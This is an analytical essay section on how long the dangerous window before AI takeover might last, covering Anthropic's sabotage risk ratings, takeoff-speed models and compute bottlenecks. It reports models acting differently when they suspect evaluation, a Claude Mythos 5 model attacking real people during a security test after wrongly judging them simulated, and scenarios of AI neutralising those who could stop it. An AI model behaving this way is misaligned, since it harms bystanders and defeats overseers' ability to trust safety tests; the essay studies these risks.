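Anthropic rates the risk that misaligned behaviour by its own models will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models in use in summer 2025, and the February 2026 report concluded almost the same. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was also very low, but higher than for its predecessors because the model was more capable and people used it with more autonomy. In August the company raised its rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating was still low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.

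The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the November rating, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes", since Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement. Outsiders have had limited means of checking that judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August rating, it relied solely on what Anthropic had written (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

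A low rating doesn't specify a probability, so it could correspond to a hazard of 0.01 a month or 0.0001, which would lead to very different totals over several years. It also covers only one company's models and leaves out some of the danger they could pose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report treats the risks from automated AI research separately.

Much of the evidence about how a model behaves comes from tests, and models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as people intend when it could do otherwise.

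A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 looked more narrowly for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Using tools that read a model's internal states, it found such cases in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results.

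A model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence that it is safe, because a test is informative only if a dangerous model would be likely to fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and would misbehave whenever it did not suspect a test. If a dangerous model would always suspect a test, a hundred clean results leave that chance at 10%, since a safe model would have produced the same results. If a dangerous model would have a 96% chance of suspecting each test, it would have only about a 2% chance of passing all hundred, so a clean record lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.2%.

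Even at a rate of 96%, testing would still have some use if the model did not recognise the test in the other 4% of cases. But it may have recognised some of those tests without mentioning it. AISI has reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

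Bad behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is still a bad sign. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness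 of being evaluated.

If Anthropic's rating is right, the window had probably not opened by the end of 2026, at least for that company's models. The tests give only moderate support for this. Anthropic attributed the higher risk in April to greater capability and more autonomous use. These factors would also bring later models closer to the window, even if their goals were no worse.

### Economic growth as a marker for the end

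The growth rate of world output is an obvious way to mark the end of the window, because governments already collect the figures and an economy that doubled every month would clearly be changing too fast for people to keep up. Researchers can also look for precedents in past growth. AI Impacts, for example, searched for exceptions to Christiano's rule that a slower doubling of output comes before a faster one.

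Whether a case counts as an exception can depend on where the intervals begin. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. AI Impacts doesn't count this as an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output then shrank, so some of the later growth may have been recovery. The oldest exception, around the beginning of agriculture, depends on an extrapolation. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate. These output figures contain no information about when people lose control of a technology.

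Steady progress in AI can also look sudden in output figures. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI output is a perfect substitute for theirs and grows by the same factor every year.

| Year | AI output, tripling each year | Growth of total output | AI output, growing tenfold each year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | – | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.4% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
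| 2 | 11 | 7.1% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% | 10 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 82% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 1,000 | 450% |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the four years before the first year in which it doubles. A little growth in human output is enough to complete the four-year doubling, so this only just counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output barely changes for three years and then rises sharply. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

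Christiano worked out the tripling case in answer to this argument, but he expects a more gradual rise in practice. AI that can do only part of a job makes the person who does the rest more productive, so output should start to grow before AI can replace anyone. A critic replied that such gains are small enough to ignore. Christiano did raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, from about 30% to 40–50%, but he put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary.

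### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study and later founder of the AI Futures Project, thinks forecasters pay too much attention to economic growth. Kokotajlo would rather know the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This loss would probably be gradual, though it could happen on the day a company deploys a particular system.

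Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the advances and the delays may differ. AI has to be useful across much of the economy to speed up growth, and companies may need years to adopt it. A point of no return may only require AI to neutralise the people who could stop it. There is no particular reason for the two to happen together, and Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come first.

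Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear who would control much of the world, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and the conquests took centuries, not months. But they show that power can change hands on a huge scale without any obvious change in world output, because conquest mostly transfers wealth and control from one group to another.

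New technology can slow growth at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarising research on inventions such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, note that output may fall while businesses pay to reorganise around them. Dangerous activity could also be absent from output figures if it involved few payments.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, economic output is a misleading measure of takeoff speed. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to overcome its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, even though people lose control near the beginning.

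Christiano still expects growth to speed up first, because companies can develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies and so could put one system to wide use in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is plausible for software but less convincing where the law requires licences or trials. In those cases, Yudkowsky's point that a takeover needs no legal approval supports Kokotajlo's view. Even if Christiano is right about the order, the two dates could be years apart.

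The point of no return reflects why the window matters better than any growth rate does, but it is very hard to observe. People might not recognise it until long afterwards. It also depends on what they are willing to do, since a government prepared to shut down its data centres could still change course when a less determined one could not.

### Levels of AI ability

Levels of AI ability are easier to test for, and the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of them. One such level is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. At that level, AI could build its own successors with little human help, from inside a company that depends on it, but people might still be running almost everything outside the company. SAR therefore makes more sense as a marker for the start of the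 window than the end.

Gan ends the dangerous period at a later point, when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives. Examiners could in principle check for TED-AI by comparing AI with leading experts field by field. But an AI's ability does not determine whether people control it. People might keep control of TED-AI for years if it ran in a few closely supervised data centres, and they might lose control to weaker AI if they had let it run their armed forces.

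Superintelligence requires a larger lead over the best people than TED-AI does, but there is no agreed measure of how much larger. This makes it hard to date precisely, although it may be closer to the stage at which human supervision becomes hopeless.

### One timeline, two lengths

The choice of markers can matter more than any disagreement about the pace of AI. In this imagined timeline, every date is invented.

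| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI systems could take over if they tried |
| 9 | SAR |
| 21 | TED-AI |
| 26 | Point of no return |
| 33 | Superintelligence |
| 54 | World output completes its first one-year doubling |
| 66 | World output doubles in a month |

For the same future, the window lasts 12 months if it runs from SAR to TED-AI, but 66 months if it runs from the first systems able to take over to the first monthly doubling of output. Shlegeris's guess of one or two years would fit only the shorter window.

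A risk estimate has to use the same markers for the length of the window and for the hazard. A state hazard of 0.02 a month gives a 21% chance of takeover over 12 months and a 73% chance over 66. If a researcher estimated that hazard for the months between SAR and TED-AI, multiplying it by 66 would also apply it to earlier months with weaker systems and to the last 40 months, when people have already lost most of their ability to reduce the risk.

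The longer measurement would also mislead anyone planning safety work. A three-year research programme starting in month 0 would appear to finish with 30 months to spare, but it would actually finish ten months after the point of no return.

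## How long is the window if automated AI research sets the pace?

If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the window could be far shorter than past progress would suggest, because each improvement adds to the research labour available for the next. How much shorter depends largely on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Estimates of the window's length range from a few months to more than ten years, mostly because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

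### How AI research could feed on itself

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can then run a great many copies. Around 2023, Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, did the arithmetic for OpenAI's GPT-4 in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. By one outside estimate, training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If training lasted four months, the chips performed about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Davidson estimated that the model needs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The same chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

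The number of copies a company can run grows with each larger model. Davidson supposed that every generation has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learns from ten times as much data. Training then takes 100 times as much computing power, but running a copy takes only ten times as much, so a company with enough chips to train the new model can run ten times as many copies as before. After two more generations, it could run about 30 million. If each copy were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow about 100,000-fold, from a few hundred people to the equivalent of tens of millions.

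These AI workers would improve AI software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data that determine what a given set of chips can do. A worker thinks of an experiment, writes the code, runs it on some of the company's chips and interprets the result. Some successful experiments show how to get the same performance from less computing power, so the company can run more copies on the chips it already has. Others show how to make the next model a better researcher. Either way, the company has more AI labour for the next round of research without buying more chips.

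The feedback loop in automated AI research has a delay, because many improvements have no effect until the company trains a new model that uses them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs.

Davidson's best guess in the essay was that AI would take less than a year to go from matching experts at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily. This wouldn't require a sudden jump in ability, because a vastly larger workforce would make continuous progress much faster.

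### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

A research staff 100,000 times as large wouldn't make progress 100,000 times as fast. Many of the workers would duplicate each other's efforts or wait for chips to run their experiments, and the easy ideas would run out. Economists who study innovation capture both effects in an equation for how quickly a technology improves:

*g* = *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

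Here *A* is the level of AI software, *g* is its growth rate and *R* is the research effort, in units chosen so that the equation needs no other constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. With λ at 0.6, ten times the effort makes progress only about four times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4, a team of constant size improves the software only 40% as fast once the software is ten times better.

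As long as people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in step with *A*, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much AI labour. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

*g* = *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

The growth rate now rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the ratio λ/β as *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. *r* is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1.5, one doubling of the workforce leads to one and a half doublings of the software. These add another one and a half doublings of the workforce, which is more than the one doubling that started the loop.

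In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), each doubling of research speed takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling takes four months, an invented figure. Ten doublings would make research about 1,000 times as fast.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
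| 2.06 | 30% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.47 | 20% shorter | 16 days | 18 months |
| 1.18 | 10% shorter | 1.5 months | 26 months |
| 1.00 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.88 | 10% longer | 9 months | 64 months |
| 0.79 | 20% longer | 21 months | 104 months |

The full series of doublings takes a year and a half if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and almost nine years if each takes 20% more. The corresponding values of *r*, about 1.5 and 0.8, are close enough that a modest error in measuring either exponent could lead us to mistake one case for the other. An error in the length of the first doubling matters much less, since starting with two months instead of four only halves each total.

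If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of them would fit into 20 months. Software can't improve without limit on the same chips, so progress would eventually have to slow down. Where that limit lies affects how strong AI becomes more than how long it takes to get there. The first five of the ten doublings take more than 13 of the 18 months, and the last five, in which research becomes another 32 times as fast, take less than five. People would therefore spend most of the 18 months with the weaker systems and have very little time to study the strongest ones.

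### Davidson's three-year estimate

Davidson had already tried to estimate the length of takeoff with a much fuller model, which includes chips and money as well as software. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) sets out some of the model's main lessons. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but later forecasters adopted much of its approach.

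The model builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could do everything people do, and when companies could afford it. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's version, companies spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything.

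Davidson tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. A company that uses ten times as many chips, with algorithms that need a third as much computation, has 30 times the effective compute. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could do 100%. Davidson's best guess was that training the 100% AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% AI.

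The length of takeoff depends on how quickly companies cross that gap. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years to cross at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Davidson's median of about three years corresponds to average growth of roughly 22-fold a year.

Some of this growth comes from AI's contribution to research. Davidson thought that when AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This speedup grows as AI takes over more of the work. In the simulations, AI's help made the whole transition about 2.5 times as fast.

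Davidson gave probabilities for several lengths of takeoff, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The table also has Davidson's figures for two variations.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Main estimate | Counting tasks in AI research only | If training the final AI takes far less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
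| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured by the automation of AI research instead of the whole economy, because Davidson expected AI to automate its own field first. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so the main estimate measures takeoff from a point when progress has already sped up.

In the last column, training the final AI takes about 10<sup>31</sup> operations with the algorithms of 2020, compared with 10<sup>36</sup> in the main estimate. This makes takeoff faster partly because companies would reach the goal while they could still expand quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for training. If the goal is far away, they will have used up that source of growth before takeoff begins.

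The 10,000-fold gap isn't based on a measurement, and Davidson saw good reasons why it could be much smaller or much larger. Human brains have about three times as many connections between neurons as chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs only about ten times as much computation. If a gap of roughly that size separates AI that can do a fifth of the work from AI that can do all of it, companies would cross it in nine months at a growth rate of 22-fold a year.

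On the other hand, AI's strengths are very uneven, and it can master tasks that reward memory or vast practice long before it can do the rest. Most people farmed in 1700, and people have since automated perhaps more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that workers did then, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. AI could similarly automate 20% of today's tasks with methods that wouldn't lead to automating the rest. The argument from chimpanzees leaves this possibility out because it treats intelligence as a single scale. Davidson still found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model without assuming that the final AI would need at least 10<sup>38</sup> operations to train.

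The window would start partway through the three years and end up to a year after them. Davidson expected AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Superintelligence would follow less than a year after AI could do 100%, unless people chose to go slower. If progress from 20% to 100% were steady over the three years, going from 60% to 100% would take 18 months, and going from 85% to 100% would take about seven. Adding up to a year for the step to superintelligence gives a window of between seven months and two and a half years. Shlegeris's guess of one or two years falls inside that range, though accelerating progress would move the estimate towards the lower end.

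Davidson described the probabilities as very much in flux and not robust. With Davidson's original settings, the model's date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would also shorten takeoff, because companies would cross a gap of any given size sooner.

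### What software could do on its own

At Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson later studied a narrower case called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The growth equation applies most directly to this case, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether *r* is above 1.

In principle, researchers can estimate *r* from past data. If the efficiency of algorithms and the effort behind it have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. But efficiency and effort are both hard to measure. In 2023 Davidson cited two estimates of how long image-recognition algorithms had taken to double in efficiency. OpenAI estimated 16 months, and the research group Epoch estimated ten.

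Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubled every 12 months over the same period. Epoch's estimate then gives an *r* of 1.2, and OpenAI's gives 0.75. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 25 months using Epoch's estimate and 140 using OpenAI's. The loop would speed up in the first case and slow down in the second, even though both estimates measure the same trend. Research effort is no easier to measure, since it could mean the number of researchers, their pay or the chips they use for experiments.

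Davidson and Tom Houlden used trends of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They looked mainly at how the computing power AI needs to reach the same performance has fallen over time. They then raised their estimate, because better software also lets a company build more capable AI with the same computing power. They converted these gains into a number of additional workers.

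The AI Futures Project doubts that research labour is best measured by the number of workers. It expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from AI that is better at choosing and interpreting experiments, for which more researchers of the same ability are a poor substitute. This disagreement affects how *r* is estimated. Davidson and Houlden estimate it from the history of algorithms, while the AI Futures Project has to estimate how quickly AI's judgement will improve, for which there is much less historical evidence.

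Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a simple model of Davidson's leads to superintelligence in around a year. That result depends on assuming an accelerating loop from the outset, so it is not evidence that *r* is above 1.

### How fast research would go at first

How fast AI would progress once AI research is fully automated is also uncertain. In early 2025, Greenblatt guessed that progress would become about 20 times as fast and stay that way for a few months or a few years. Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that progress would speed up only slightly or not at all. The most likely reason for this would be that AI researchers, however capable and numerous, have to wait for experiments to run on the same limited set of chips.

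Greenblatt's median estimate was that the first year after full automation would bring algorithmic progress equivalent to needing 100,000 to a million times less computation for the same result. If algorithms normally double in efficiency every ten months, as Epoch estimates, that much progress would otherwise take 14 to 17 years. Progress over the year would therefore average 14 to 17 times the normal speed, which fits reasonably well with a 20-fold speed-up that declines a little.

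If a workforce 100,000 times as large, as in Davidson's essay, made research only 20 times as fast, λ would be about 0.26. With the λ of 0.6 used earlier, research would become 1,000 times as fast. Greenblatt's rough picture of how companies use their chips helps explain why a low λ is plausible. He estimated that OpenAI was using about half of its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for customers. After full automation, a company might use a fifth to run its AI researchers, three fifths for their experiments and a fifth for training. Experiments would then get only a fifth more computing power than before, even though the company would have stopped serving nearly all its customers.

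Whether progress then accelerates depends on β as well as λ. Even with a low λ, a loop that starts with a modest jump can still speed up with each doubling if ideas get harder to find only slowly.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasting model covers chips and people as well as software, and follows AI through several levels of ability. The first is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. A later level, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), must also match the company's best researcher at planning research, using 1% of the company's computing power.

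The later levels describe AI's general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Superintelligence must outperform the best people at these jobs by twice as much as those people outperform a typical professional. This definition of superintelligence is more exact than usual, but the model simulates only AI research in any detail, and the AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

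**Coding labour.** The model combines the work of human programmers and AI into one quantity. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. More coding labour lets researchers run their experiments sooner. Past a certain point, extra labour helps very little because the company has run out of chips to run the experiments on.

**Research taste** is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It becomes the main source of acceleration after the Automated Coder, because it makes each experiment more valuable without using more chips. In the August 2026 version, the three forecasters' central estimates were that a top researcher gets 4 to 4.35 times as much from an experiment as a typical researcher does.

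They disagreed more about how quickly AI's research taste improves. The model measures this as the number of standard deviations AI gains per year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation here is a unit for how widely human researchers differ in skill. The AI Futures Project reports central estimates of 2.3 from Eli Lifland, 2.69 from Brendan Halstead and 3 from Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 after seeing early results from a test of AI's research taste.

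These two estimates, together with the rate at which ideas get harder to find, determine whether better taste can sustain an explosion without new chips or better coding. In the median case of the December 2025 version it can't, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, as in the bottom row of the table of doublings. Each doubling takes less time than the last in 38% of the simulations, and less than 70% as long in 17%.

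In April 2025, the same group had been much more confident of an explosion. In the model behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of a fast takeoff, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. The change came mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how long AI had taken to pass through the range of human ability in other skills. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at the old ratio and 104 at the new one.

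Those totals count only improvements in research taste. In the full model, companies also keep adding chips and AI keeps getting better at coding, so takeoff is faster than the ratio alone would imply. The group ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In some, takeoff took months. In others, it lasted more than ten years, or the intelligence explosion stalled until the company had more chips. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, superintelligence came less than a year after the Automated Coder in 26% of simulations and less than three years after it in 43%.

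Lifland then raised these figures by hand to 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software, but Lifland thought they might make a substantial difference within a year. Lifland also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The adjustments raised the estimated chance of superintelligence arriving within three years from below 50% to above it.

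For the shorter period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, Lifland's median dates around the start of 2026 were mid-2032 and January 2035. These are two and a half years apart, though the difference between two median dates isn't quite the same as the median time between the two events. Kokotajlo's forecasts were earlier. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and that he gave even odds of SAR before 2029, just over a year later.

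The group clarified in August that all its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore estimate the length of the window if nobody deliberately slows development.

### How much of this is judgement

The measured data in the AI Futures Model are mainly past growth in computing power and trends in AI test performance. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considered it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted its estimate of takeoff length less than its estimate of when the Automated Coder would arrive.

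The very long and very short takeoffs in Halstead's forecast depend heavily on two adjustments that Halstead made in August 2026. Both are reasonable, but they are guesses. To allow for AI's help in making chips, Halstead set a maximum length for each simulated takeoff to TED-AI, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

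A more complicated model doesn't necessarily give a better answer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 adjustable values, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. One of those 33 controls whether AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, grows faster than exponentially. METR found that changing this value alone could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

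That value concerns when takeoff starts, but in the AI Futures Model an earlier takeoff also tends to be faster. Among the simulations in which AI that fully automates coding arrives in 2027, 35% have successive doublings that get shorter at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. If AI is good at speeding up research, takeoff both starts sooner and takes less time. The group also assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding will probably improve quickly at research taste.

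Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. If the Automated Coder takes decades to arrive, companies will have built up an enormous stock of chips by then, and the first methods that work will probably use them inefficiently. Researchers could make very rapid progress just by removing the waste. On this argument, a late start would lead to an extremely fast takeoff, so a long wait wouldn't be a reason to expect a long window.

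Treating research taste as a single skill may also make takeoff look too fast. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), splits it into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large training run. AI can practise this, because the large run shows whether the judgement was right. The other is judging whether a better score on a measure makes a model more useful in the real world. Feedback on this is slow, and a model can game the measure.

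If both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, this version of the model reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only 0.5, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, like most of the other figures, but the distinction seems sound, since developers have generally found it easier to train AI where they can check the answers. Slower improvement wouldn't necessarily delay the danger. An AI that is poor at judging which research is valuable might still be very good at breaking into computers, in which case the window would open at about the same time and last longer.

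## What could make the window last many years?

The window could last many years if no amount of AI labour can speed up some essential part of AI progress. Experiments need chips, physical tests take time, and companies need years to build factories or reorganise around a new technology. These constraints would slow the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. They would lengthen the window only if they caused delays after AI was able to take over, since earlier delays would just make the window open later.

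### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes less than a day, but the other 20 days remain. The project takes 20.8 days, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, then

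overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster and the rest is no faster, the overall speed-up is 4.8. Making AI infinitely fast at that 80% would raise the speed-up only to 5, while extending the 100-fold gain to 95% of the work would raise it to about 17.

A bottleneck of this size doesn't produce a very long window by itself. If algorithms normally double in efficiency every ten months, a 10,000-fold improvement takes about 11 years at that pace and a little over two years at 4.8 times that pace. For the window to last a decade, the speed-up would have to be much smaller, or ideas would have to get much harder to find.

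The speed-up might also be temporary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that one's use to zero would only halve the total. Other improvements have a natural limit, since a program that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can at most double it. Progress could then speed up briefly and stall. If the stall came just after AI became able to take over, people might live alongside dangerous systems for years.

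The argument from Amdahl's law is weak mainly because it holds the slow share of the work fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how fast that share shrinks. Each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If people start with 20% of the work, they keep 8% after one doubling and 3% after two, and the highest possible speed-up rises from 5 times to 12 and then 31. At the pace since 2023, two doublings take about nine months. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software, so two doublings would take about 19 months on a fixed stock of chips.

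An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over more tasks and the same chips to supply more and more AI labour. Without that growth in labour, the company would spread a fixed workforce over more tasks. Tadepalli drew values for the rates of automation and labour growth from the ranges in published evidence, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. That figure is not a probability, because the ranges come from noisy historical data. In 80% of the draws, the supply of AI labour limited progress more than automation did. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

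### Plenty of labour, not enough chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for the research effort *R* that a company gets from labour *L* and computing power *K* is

*R* = (*aK*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here *a* is the weight of computing power. In the table below, *a* is 0.2 (an invented figure), the chips are fixed, and research effort starts at 1. The rows for 0 and 1 show the values the formula approaches.

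| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 625 |
| 1 | 40 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 71 | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Whenever σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour produces only a limited research effort with a fixed supply of chips, and progress eventually slows if ideas keep getting harder to find. But the limit may be too high to matter. When σ is 0.8, it is 625 times the original effort, which allows a great deal of progress before chips become the constraint.

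*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, based on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, wages rose relative to the price of computing power. If chips can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

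Whitfill and Wu got a σ of about zero from the same data when they changed one assumption. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so they measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the latest model a company could run. On this view, companies bought more chips per employee because experiments had become bigger, and the chips did not replace employees.

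The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion. If σ is 2.58, a software explosion depends on whether *r*, from the growth equation for AI software, is above 1. But if σ is near zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if that were true, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

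The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two figures may count different things. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

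Even if experiments are the bottleneck, AI might learn more from each one. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but AI may become better at it than people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that AI researchers could switch to methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments.

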